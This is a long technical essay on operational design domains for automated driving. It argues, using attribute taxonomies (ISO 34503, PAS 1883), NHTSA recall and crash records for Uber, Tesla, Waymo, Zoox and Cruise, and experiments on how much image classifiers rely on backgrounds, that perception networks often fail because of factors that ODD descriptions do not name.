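# Operating-domain attributes and the actual causes of perception failure in automated driving

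## How operating domains are described and what a perception network receives

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can do all the work of driving for a sustained period, including steering, braking, monitoring the road and planning manoeuvres. Developers rarely offer such a system for all roads in all weather. One company runs driverless taxis inside a mapped part of a city, while a carmaker may sell a feature that drives in slow motorway traffic and asks the driver to take over when the jam clears. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions it is designed for. Developers describe it in ordinary words, such as road type, rainfall, fog and time of day, so that passengers, regulators and engineers can all understand it.

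The perception system consists of the sensors, signal processing and neural networks that turn the surroundings into a list of objects, lanes and signs. It works on sensor data rather than ODD attributes. Cameras produce arrays of numbers, and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, produces clouds of points. A network that receives these data can miss a pedestrian on a dry road at noon, well inside the ODD, because of some feature of the input that no ODD description mentions. A developer who shows that the test data include every road type and kind of weather listed in the ODD proves a good deal if such failures are rare, but much less if they are the usual way for perception to fail.

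### The definition and its purposes

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system can bring itself to a safe stop without help, and at Level 5 it has no operational design domain (ODD) limits. The technically equivalent edition that SAE published under the same title with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives typical examples of ODD-limited features, such as a Level 3 system for dense traffic on access-controlled freeways and a Level 4 system for a geo-fenced city centre.

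J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which developers specifically designed a system or one of its features. The definition mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics, but the phrase "including, but not limited to" leaves the list open. Because the definition concerns design, it would still fit even if a system failed badly in conditions within its ODD. The introduction to ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) makes a stronger claim, describing the ODD as the operating conditions within which the system "can perform the dynamic driving task (DDT) safely". The step from "designed for" to "safe in" is easy to overlook, and it requires evidence.

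Much of the early demand for operating-domain descriptions was for communication. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme under SAE, wrote a best-practice document for developers, state authorities, road operators and the public. It wanted common terms so that people's expectations would match what the vehicles can do. AVSC (2020) also cautioned that the perception systems of automated vehicles, and the algorithms that combine their inputs, "vary significantly from human capabilities".

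The consortium gave rain as an example. An ODD description may contain the words "moderate rain", yet the vehicle need not measure rainfall. The words stand in for how much the rain blocks the sensors and how that blockage, combined with other variables, affects the whole system. They give a reader a "reasonable (not exact) expectation" of when the vehicle will be available. AVSC added that, because a vehicle will not perceive many of these variables as people do, the terms may not suit a later analysis of how it should have behaved. The industry's own experts thus offered the vocabulary to help people understand an ODD, not to specify what a perception system can handle.

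City councils can also put an ODD into a procurement specification, and insurers can use one to judge a deployment. Engineers derive test scenarios from it, as ISO 34503 requires. The vocabulary of ODDs suits conversation with passengers, but it is now also used to organise evidence about neural networks. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in 2026 that Andreas Richter, an engineering programme manager at Volkswagen, described scenario-based testing as the original purpose of ODD definitions and said that more and more processes now need them. ASAM, an association that sets automotive data standards, has published OpenODD, a format that lets software read and exchange these definitions.

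### Three branches of attributes

ISO 34503 arranges attributes in a tree with three main branches. An attribute is a named property of the operating conditions, such as rainfall or junction type, with a set of possible values.

Scenery elements are the fixed parts of the environment. They include zones (such as school zones, ports and streets where tall buildings disturb signal reception), junctions, special structures and the drivable area, which the standard divides further by road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. The entries can be quite detailed. Lane markings, for instance, may be clear, blurred, absent or temporary.

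FAME's *Environmental condition* (2025), an EU-funded glossary built on the ISO text, divides environmental conditions into weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity. Weather includes air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall. To illustrate the precision required, ISO gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, whose developer should write that limit into the ODD rather than just "rain".

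ISO divides dynamic elements, the movable ones, into traffic agents and the vehicle itself. The British specification that informed the ISO standard, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), goes into more detail, sorting traffic by density, volume, flow rate, type of agent and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. BSI, Britain's standards body, has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the ISO standard. The guide's scope, given in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. ISO also lets users extend the list of attributes.

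Khastgir notes that rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, that its effect may depend on the mix of drop sizes, and that a vehicle may meet far heavier rain than the area's average. Visibility is based on human sight, so it applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) describes a testbed at Cardington in England where cameras, lidars and radars viewed known targets in changing weather for about two years. Such tests are needed because engineers cannot predict what a sensor will deliver from a weather label alone.

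### One street, described twice

For example, an automated car is on a side street in drizzle at dusk in November. Forty metres ahead, a man in a grey coat steps off the kerb between two parked vans, with a grey roller shutter behind him. A description of this scene in the ODD vocabulary, with the finer values from PAS 1883, looks like this.

| Branch | Attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Road type | Minor or local road |
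| | Lane marking | Blurred |
| | Surface | Asphalt, wet |
| | Junction | T-junction, no signals |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | Light, below 2.5 mm/h |
| | Illumination | Between 1 and 2,000 lux, street lights on |
| | Particulates | None |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic agents | Pedestrian, parked vehicles |
| | Vehicle speed | 30 km/h |

Light passes through the windscreen and the camera's lens onto a chip, a grid of light-sensitive cells behind a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, so each cell records the brightness of only one colour. An image signal processor (ISP) turns the readings into a picture. It fills in the two missing colours at each point from neighbouring cells, suppresses noise, corrects the colour cast from street lights, sharpens edges and compresses the wide range of brightness in a scene such as a wet street at dusk, typically into 256 levels per colour. Engineers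 choose the settings for each operation, and different settings would produce a different picture from the same light.

The network receives a camera image as an array of numbers, about 6.2 million of them for 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each. If the lens covers 60 degrees, a man 1.75 metres tall at forty metres appears about 73 pixels high and 21 wide, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the image. The lidar times the echoes of its laser pulses and computes a distance from each. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 vertically, roughly twenty points land on him.

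The networks use these inputs to produce a list of objects. Each entry has a class, a box that marks the object's position, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For this street, the list might contain a van at 0.97, another van at 0.94 and a pedestrian at 0.30. Software usually drops entries with scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the planning software, which decides how the car moves, receives the two vans but not the pedestrian between them.

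Changing the coat to red or the shutter to brick, or moving the man half a metre to the left, alters thousands of numbers in the array but none of the nine lines in the table. Thirty attributes with five values each would allow about 10²¹ combinations, while the number of possible arrays of the size just described has about fifteen million digits. Nearly all of those arrays look like television static and will never occur, so the comparison somewhat overstates the problem. The number of possible arrays also would not matter if the network handled every picture of a drizzly side street at dusk equally well. Whether it does depends on what the network responds to, which depends on its training.

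### How a detector comes by its responses

A detector is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, people first draw boxes around the objects in a large collection of images and label each box "pedestrian", "car" and so on. The detector processes an image and puts out its own boxes and scores. A formula, the loss, measures how far these are from the human labels. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and shifts all of them slightly in the helpful direction. It repeats this over the whole collection, many times. In symbols, training searches for the weights θ that make the average loss

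(1/N) Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

small, where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its labels, f the detector and N the number of images.

This expression does not define what a person is, so training favours any feature that predicts the label "pedestrian". A weight change that makes the detector respond to legs lowers the loss if legs go together with that label. A change that makes it respond to paving stones also lowers the loss if pedestrians in the collection mostly stand on pavements. Engineers call the link between paving stones and pedestrians a spurious correlation because it holds in the data but does not define the object.

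Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that of 1,000 labelled pedestrians, 950 stand on a pavement and 50 on the roadway, while of 1,000 comparison patches without a pedestrian, 300 show pavement and 700 show roadway. Pavement is then about three times as common around a pedestrian as elsewhere (0.95 against 0.30), and roadway is one-fourteenth as common (0.05 against 0.70). Suppose also that the man's shape alone gives odds of 6 to 1 that he is a pedestrian. If shape and background are independent cues, multiplying these odds by the background ratio gives 19 to 1 on the pavement, a confidence of 0.95, and 6 to 14 on the roadway, a confidence of 0.30. The lower score is the better estimate given the training data, but it comes when the car most needs to detect him. Real networks do not treat cues as independent in this way, and only experiments can show how strongly they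 rely on backgrounds, but the effect is in this direction.

A miss occurs when the list has no matching entry above the threshold for an object that is there, and a false alarm occurs when the list has an entry for an object that is not. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. At 0.25 the man in the grey coat would make the list, but so would more shadows and reflections, and the car might brake hard for them with another vehicle close behind. A miss in a single frame usually does little harm because the software follows objects from frame to frame. But at 30 km/h a car covers more than eight metres in a second, and a persistent feature of the picture, like a coat that matches the shutter, can cause the same miss in every frame of that second.

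### Cells, claims and the region where a network works

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) supplies a convenient notation for the first description of the street. It defines an operational domain as a set of tuples, each of which holds one value for every attribute. All situations that share a tuple form an attribute cell. The situations with the grey coat and the red coat, on the same street at the same dusk, belong to the same cell.

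A coverage claim is a statement that the training or test data contain enough examples of the ODD's attribute values, or of their combinations. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, lists assessing dataset coverage as one use of an ODD. Hawkins warns that if an important condition is missing from the ODD, the assurance process may never consider it, which can lead to an unanticipated hazard. In Hawkins's judgement, none of the published attribute lists would claim to guarantee completeness.

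The matching term for the network is the competence region, the set of sensor inputs on which a given network performs acceptably. *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (2019) defines a model as competent at an input if its error there is below a chosen tolerance δ. Nobody can check this on the road, where the right answer is unknown. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023) offers a practical substitute. It uses a score s(x) to estimate how likely the classifier is to lack competence on input x, and defines the region as all inputs with s(x) ≤ α. One option is to set α so that 95% of familiar data falls inside the region. A lower α normally raises accuracy but rejects more inputs. (That literature also calls the share of accepted inputs "coverage", which is unrelated to coverage of an ODD.) In both papers, the inputs x are the raw data a model receives,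 and neither definition involves road types or rain.

A hidden factor is a property that changes a network's error rate but is not among the listed attributes. Contrast between clothing and background could be one. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that in one attribute cell a detector misses 1% of pedestrians who stand out from their background and 40% of those who blend in. If 1% of the pedestrians in the test data blend in, the measured miss rate for the cell is 1.4%. In a city where people wear dark coats all winter and 15% blend in, the same network misses nearly 7% in the same cell, because the miss rate depends on the share of pedestrians who blend in, which the attribute list does not record.

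ISO concedes that, in all practical cases, an ODD definition will not cover everything in the real environment. The remedy in ISO 34503 is a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD, which depends on detecting the exit. Rain above the limit is an exit, at least if the vehicle can measure or infer it, but a grey coat in front of a grey shutter is not, because every listed attribute is still within bounds. Changing the form of the definition does not solve this problem. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which include everything except what the developer excludes, from restrictive ones, which include only what the developer specifies. With either form, the developer can only admit or exclude things the vocabulary names.

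Camera settings and the condition of the lens also affect the pixel array, but they are part of the vehicle rather than its surroundings. ISO 34503 covers vehicle-internal aspects in a non-binding annex. By contrast, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Mendiboure and colleagues that has "vehicle capabilities" as a main category.

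A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that can arise without any electrical or software fault, for example when a system that relies on sensing fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. It notes that such hazards are especially relevant where machine learning is involved. They begin with an insufficiency, which is a weakness in the specification or performance of a component. A triggering condition, which is a specific condition of the scenario, activates the weakness. The component's output is then deficient, and the vehicle may behave hazardously. A triggering condition can be a listed attribute. Hawkins gives the example of a camera that works poorly in bright sunlight at an oblique angle, and advises developers to include lighting in the ODD for that reason. It can also be a hidden factor. Crash investigators or engineers who identify a triggering condition can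 therefore check whether the ODD vocabulary had a word for it.

In the strict sense, a covered list of attributes would tell us where the network works if the competence region were made up of whole attribute cells, so that a network that handles one drizzly side street at dusk handles them all. Probably nobody believes that of any real network. The weaker sense that matters in practice requires only that the error rate measured in each cell stay roughly the same when the streets, people's coats and the camera are new. That would hold if hidden factors were weak, or if they occurred on the road in the same proportions as in the test data.

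## Crash investigations and recalls

Public records of real failures give the first evidence on how often the cause lies outside the ODD vocabulary. Most of them come from the United States, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its software must also file a recall report (Part 573), even if it has already updated every car. NHTSA publishes these reports, but they give the manufacturer's own account of the defect.

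Some failures in these records are not perception failures. After the perception system detects the objects around the car, prediction software estimates where each one will go, and planning software chooses a path and speed. A car can detect a truck correctly and still hit it because the software wrongly predicted that the truck would turn.

The cases also differ in how well the published taxonomies, such as ISO 34503 and PAS 1883, cover them. Sometimes a taxonomy lists the condition, such as fog, but the vehicle did not recognise it. Sometimes it lists the class of object, such as a motor vehicle, but the particular object was in an unusual state. In one case, none of the taxonomies lists the deciding factor.

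### Tempe, 2018

The most detailed public account of such a failure concerns a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, obtained the car's logs, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified Herzberg.

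| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
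| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg from some 110 metres away, when it was travelling at about 70 km/h. The NTSB found that whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but it then held back the braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless emergency stops. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the safety operator, who was looking at a phone, failed to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

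The scene was ordinary in ODD terms. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the taxonomies list both pedestrians and cyclists, though a person on foot with a bicycle is a mixture of the two. The changing labels were a perception error, but they did harm by disrupting prediction. If the label had been wrong but steady, the software could probably have followed Herzberg's movement. The crash therefore involved failures in perception, prediction and planning. Investigators could establish this only because they had the logs, and later recall forms contain nothing comparable.

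### Listed conditions that the vehicle did not recognise

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone to steer, brake and change lanes, and the driver must watch the road. NHTSA began investigating it after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

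In March 2026 the agency closed this preliminary evaluation and began an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage of its defect inquiries. The closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In 2024 the investigators had asked how FSD reacts to poor visibility, but by the time of the closing they had narrowed the alleged defect to one component, the degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when conditions impair the cameras and to warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar from its cars.

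In the crashes that the investigators reviewed, this component either did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the component on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. It told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA's opening summary of the engineering analysis (2026), which has the same title, also raises concerns about the updated version. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents for the agency to examine.

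The taxonomies routinely list fog and dust under particulates, and PAS 1883 lists the position of the sun under illumination. Any test plan derived from an ODD would have included them. The failure was in determining the values of these attributes on a given road at a given moment, which ISO's fallback manoeuvre depends on. A camera-only car is badly placed to do this because glare impairs the same cameras that should detect it.

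NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla of 2 July, defines "reduced visibility" as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain may not count if the wipers deal with it, nor darkness if the headlights do. Because the definition depends on the effect on the software rather than on metres of visibility, only one of two equally dense fogs might meet it, depending on what else is in the scene. This suits an investigator looking back at a crash, but it is much less useful to a developer who must decide in advance where a car may drive, because a weather report cannot show whether the definition will be met.

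The letter contains 24 numbered requests, two of which concern what a developer can know about its own network. In Request 7, NHTSA asks which visibility conditions weaken the system, which of them it recognises and drives through, which make it hand over to the driver and, in part (d), which it cannot recognise. Tesla can answer part (d) only from evidence outside the detector, such as crash videos that people have reviewed, because the detector's output does not record the conditions it misses. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla had described limits in its data and labelling that prevented crashes from being identified uniformly, and NHTSA wrote in its closing summary that these limits could have led to under-reporting.

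In Request 15, NHTSA asked Tesla for the size of the training, validation and test sets behind two versions of the detector, and for the number of examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. The agency also asked for the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms. These results are needed as well as data on coverage because the detector is itself a trained component with a threshold, and a large stock of glare images would not guarantee that it recognises glare from a low sun over a wet road. The detector performs a narrower version of the task handled by general methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, and hidden factors can affect it just as they can affect a pedestrian detector. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla obtained six more weeks for eight of the requests, but Requests 7 and 15 remained due on 12 August.

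Tesla's public statements give no visibility limit. The July letter lists examples for Tesla to comment on, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall after one of its cars drove into heavy smoke at an active fire scene on 20 June 2026. The scene was in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Nobody was on board, and firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and a Zoox employee then guided it back out remotely. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox wrote that in certain situations its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes.

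PAS 1883 lists smoke, so its vocabulary was adequate. Zoox described its update as improving an existing ability to detect heavy smoke, and it found no similar event in its review. One event is not enough to tell whether the software generally handled smoke badly or missed this cloud for another reason, such as the lack of cones that would normally mark a closed area.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

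Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its freeway-capable cars twice in 2026 over closed lanes. The first recall followed incidents in April and May. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo said the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

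The June software updates did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo issued another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway trips nationwide. It filed the second recall on 19 November while still working on the remedy. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that these incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

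The closed-lane recalls belong with the glare and smoke cases, because roadworks and temporary lane markings are listed attributes, although Waymo's wording does not establish how much perception contributed. The April events look like recognition failures. In May the cars passed between cones, which suggests, though does not establish, that they had located the cones and that the error lay in how the software interpreted them. There were at least thirteen incidents before the June update and eleven after the summer, and the repaired software failed at other closures with the same attribute value. This makes it hard to treat "construction zone" as one condition that a network either handles or does not.

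The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned traffic that police or emergency workers direct by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer, who was then briefly hidden from view. The published account leaves unclear whether the car lost track of the officer or wrongly treated the instruction as over.

Two more Waymo recalls addressed planning errors that occurred even though perception had worked. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. In December 2025 Waymo had recalled its software because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on before the bus had switched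 off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The flood recall also shows how ODD vocabulary can be useful. On the day of the event, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It could do so because flooding is a named condition that can be forecast and located. This approach is much less suited to the sun over a particular crest, and not at all suited to the gap between two traffic cones.

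### Familiar objects in an unusual state

In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and did not follow directly behind the vehicle towing it.

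By this account the error was in prediction, since the cars detected something but misjudged its movement. A perception error may still have contributed, because prediction software starts from the position, heading and class that the perception system supplies. If the network inferred the pickup's heading from its shape, it would have supplied the wrong heading for a pickup facing backwards, and the prediction would have followed reasonably from that error. Waymo gave no cause in the form, so this remains possible.

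Although it happened at low speed, the second collision matters because all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so a scene that causes one to fail will probably cause the next one to fail too. Two human drivers would be much less likely to make the same mistake within minutes. Two of Waymo's cars ran into this configuration on the same road on the same day, though the company described it as exceptionally rare, which may well be right for the road network as a whole.

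Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors then owned, had a similar case nine months earlier. On 23 March 2023 one of its cars hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, wrote in a blog post that the car had seen the front section and identified the bus as articulated before the rear section blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the likely path of the hidden front section, so the car braked too late for the rear section, which was visibly slowing. Cruise said explicitly that detection and classification had worked, and it recalled the software in 300 vehicles. Press accounts also blamed a wrong prediction of another car's movement for a 2025 crash in Las Vegas, after which Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025).

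Waymo's collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers are harder to classify. NHTSA cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed them to how its software either detected the barrier or responded to it. The report does not separate the sixteen collisions by fault.

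For chains, at least, there is a good physical reason to suspect a detection problem. The lidar in the side-street example has rows of beams 0.4 degrees apart, so neighbouring rows are 14 centimetres apart at 20 metres. A level chain 3 centimetres thick would lie entirely between two rows about four times out of five. A sagging chain crosses more rows but returns only scattered points. Waymo's lidars probably have more closely spaced beams, and its cameras help, but a chain is still a very small target for something that can stop a car. A chain fits only loosely under the taxonomies' entries for solid barriers and automatic access control. The taxonomies also do not record thickness, which may be the property that matters.

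The clearest perception failure in this group involved a person lying beside the car. Zoox found that a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second might drive off without continuing to detect them. The company added in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that such a loss of tracking was highly unlikely while the car was in motion. PAS 1883 and its successors list vulnerable road users, so any data set with enough pedestrians would count as covering this person. The failure depended on the person's posture, their exact position next to the bodywork and the car's speed. Of these, an ODD description would normally record only the speed, and a permitted speed range starting at zero would not have indicated a problem.

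### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo set out four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
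2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole lay in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
4. No other object stood near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

Waymo did not define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the car does not swerve for a plastic bag. If so, the network detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it, which is a perception error, though not a missed detection.

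A taxonomy can record that this scene was an alley without a kerb. The score and the content of the map, however, are in the vehicle's software and data, not in the street. The ODD form for this alley would have had the same entries as the forms for many alleys where Waymo's cars avoided the poles. Waymo left the cause blank, so it is not known whether this pole scored low because of the wood, its colour, the shape of the base, the background or something else.

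The collision also required four conditions to coincide, which could make it very rare on ordinary streets but much more likely in alleys. Suppose, with invented figures, that on ordinary streets the map lacks a hard edge at 2% of poles, the score is too low for 1%, the car's path runs into 1%, and nothing else stands near 25%. If the conditions are independent, all four hold at one pole in two million. Now suppose that in alleys the map lacks a hard edge at 80% of poles, the path runs into 10% because cars pull over there, and nothing else stands near 50%. With the same 1% for the score, all four hold at one pole in 2,500, a rate 800 times as high. A fleet could pass millions of poles without incident, then start picking up passengers in alleys and hit several poles within weeks, with no change to the network. Tests that covered poles, alleys and pullovers separately would not have revealed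 the increased risk.

To fix the problem, Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and revised the maps to include a hard edge next to them. The map change works even if the network keeps giving some poles a low score. Waymo could not exclude the hazard from its operating scope, as it later did with flooded roads, because no attribute separates the low-scoring poles from the rest.

### Limits of the records

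The table sorts the cases in which perception failed or may have failed, along with the two that the manufacturers ascribed to prediction.

| Case | What the car met | Stage at fault, as far as known | Relation to the taxonomies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Person pushing a bicycle, away from a crosswalk | Perception, prediction and planning | Listed object, unusual state |
| Waymo, 2022–2024 | Chains and gates | Detection or response | Listed object, unusual state |
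| Cruise, 2023 | Articulated bus with its front hidden | Prediction | Listed object, unusual state |
| Waymo, 2023 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Prediction | Listed object, unusual state |
| Tesla, from 2023 | Glare, fog and dust | Perception and driver warning | Listed condition |
| Waymo, 2024 | Utility pole with a low damage score | Perception, map and planning | Unlisted factor |
| Zoox, 2025 | Person lying beside a stationary car | Perception | Listed object, unusual state |
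| Zoox, 2026 | Heavy smoke | Detection and response | Listed condition |
| Waymo, 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Recognition or planning | Listed condition |

A strict reader could reclassify five of these rows, because lying down or being very thin is as much a hidden factor as a low damage score. An unlisted property would then have played a part in six of the nine cases. But most of the six are weak evidence about perception. Cruise attributed the bus crash to prediction, Waymo did the same for the pickup, and Waymo's wording leaves the cause of the chain collisions unclear. In Tempe, other parts of the design made the perception error deadly. Only the Zoox case, in which a person was lying beside the car, is a clear loss of detection that depended on something outside the taxonomies.

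These nine cases cannot be used to estimate what share of perception failures each factor causes, because they include only factors that led to an event serious or public enough to be reported. If a detector loses a pedestrian for two seconds while the car is already stopping at a red light, the failure does not appear in any federal file. The files also do not record how often cars met the same factor without harm, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

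Manufacturers influence what the files contain throughout. In the Waymo forms on the towed pickup, the pole and the chains, the description of the cause is marked "NR", for "not reported". In the 2026 forms on flooding, construction zones and smoke, it is blank. Negotiation can also affect the contents. In a filing for an earlier recall, which NHTSA published, Zoox said that its preliminary view was that neither of two issues was a defect, and that it submitted the notice "in light of NHTSA's position". Without pressure from the agency, those two issues might not have entered the public record as a recall.

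Redaction removes further detail from crash records. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further deadly crashes in federal filings and questions how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, which might have been false alarms, glare or something unrelated to perception, so the crashes cannot be sorted by cause. A fuller account may emerge of a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car struck a child near a school, because the NTSB is investigating it alongside NHTSA, according to Claims Journal.

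Even a candid report has a subtler bias, because a company describing a defect to a regulator will name something a reader can picture, such as smoke, a chain or a construction zone. If a network missed a cloud of smoke because the smoke was the same grey as the road behind it, the company would still report "heavy smoke", and the case would count as a listed condition. The records therefore probably understate the role of hidden factors, though nobody knows by how much. To separate the effect of the smoke from that of its colour, investigators would have to show the same network the same scene twice with only the colour changed, which they can seldom do for a single crash.

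## Laboratory tests of what vision networks rely on

Laboratory researchers can make a paired comparison that crash investigators seldom can, by changing one property of an image and leaving the rest alone. If the network's output changes, the network relied on that property. Most of these experiments test classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, rather than detectors, and they usually use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The results still bear on driving, because developers often build detectors on networks first trained to classify ImageNet images, and some researchers have run the tests on street scenes.

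Researchers call a network's reliance on spurious correlations shortcut learning. The link between pedestrians and pavements in the side-street example was one such shortcut. That example used invented figures, and the experiments provide real ones.

### Objects on the wrong background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test images in each. A program cut the object out of each photograph and pasted it onto the background of another. In one test set, the new background came from the same class as the object. In a second set, it came from a random class. Both sets contain the same objects and paste marks, so a difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network depends on the background matching the object's class.

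ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on all of ImageNet, classified 82.3% of the objects correctly on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones, a gap of 6 points. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on all of ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points across five trained only on photographs of the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with the objects removed. These networks still labelled 40 to 50% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

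Individual backgrounds varied widely in how often they misled the classifier, which the averages do not show. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier report the background's class instead of the object's. The most misleading insect background caused 52% of the non-insect objects to be classified as insects, while most insect backgrounds did so far less often. Describing the scene as "vegetation" would not distinguish the most misleading backgrounds from the others.

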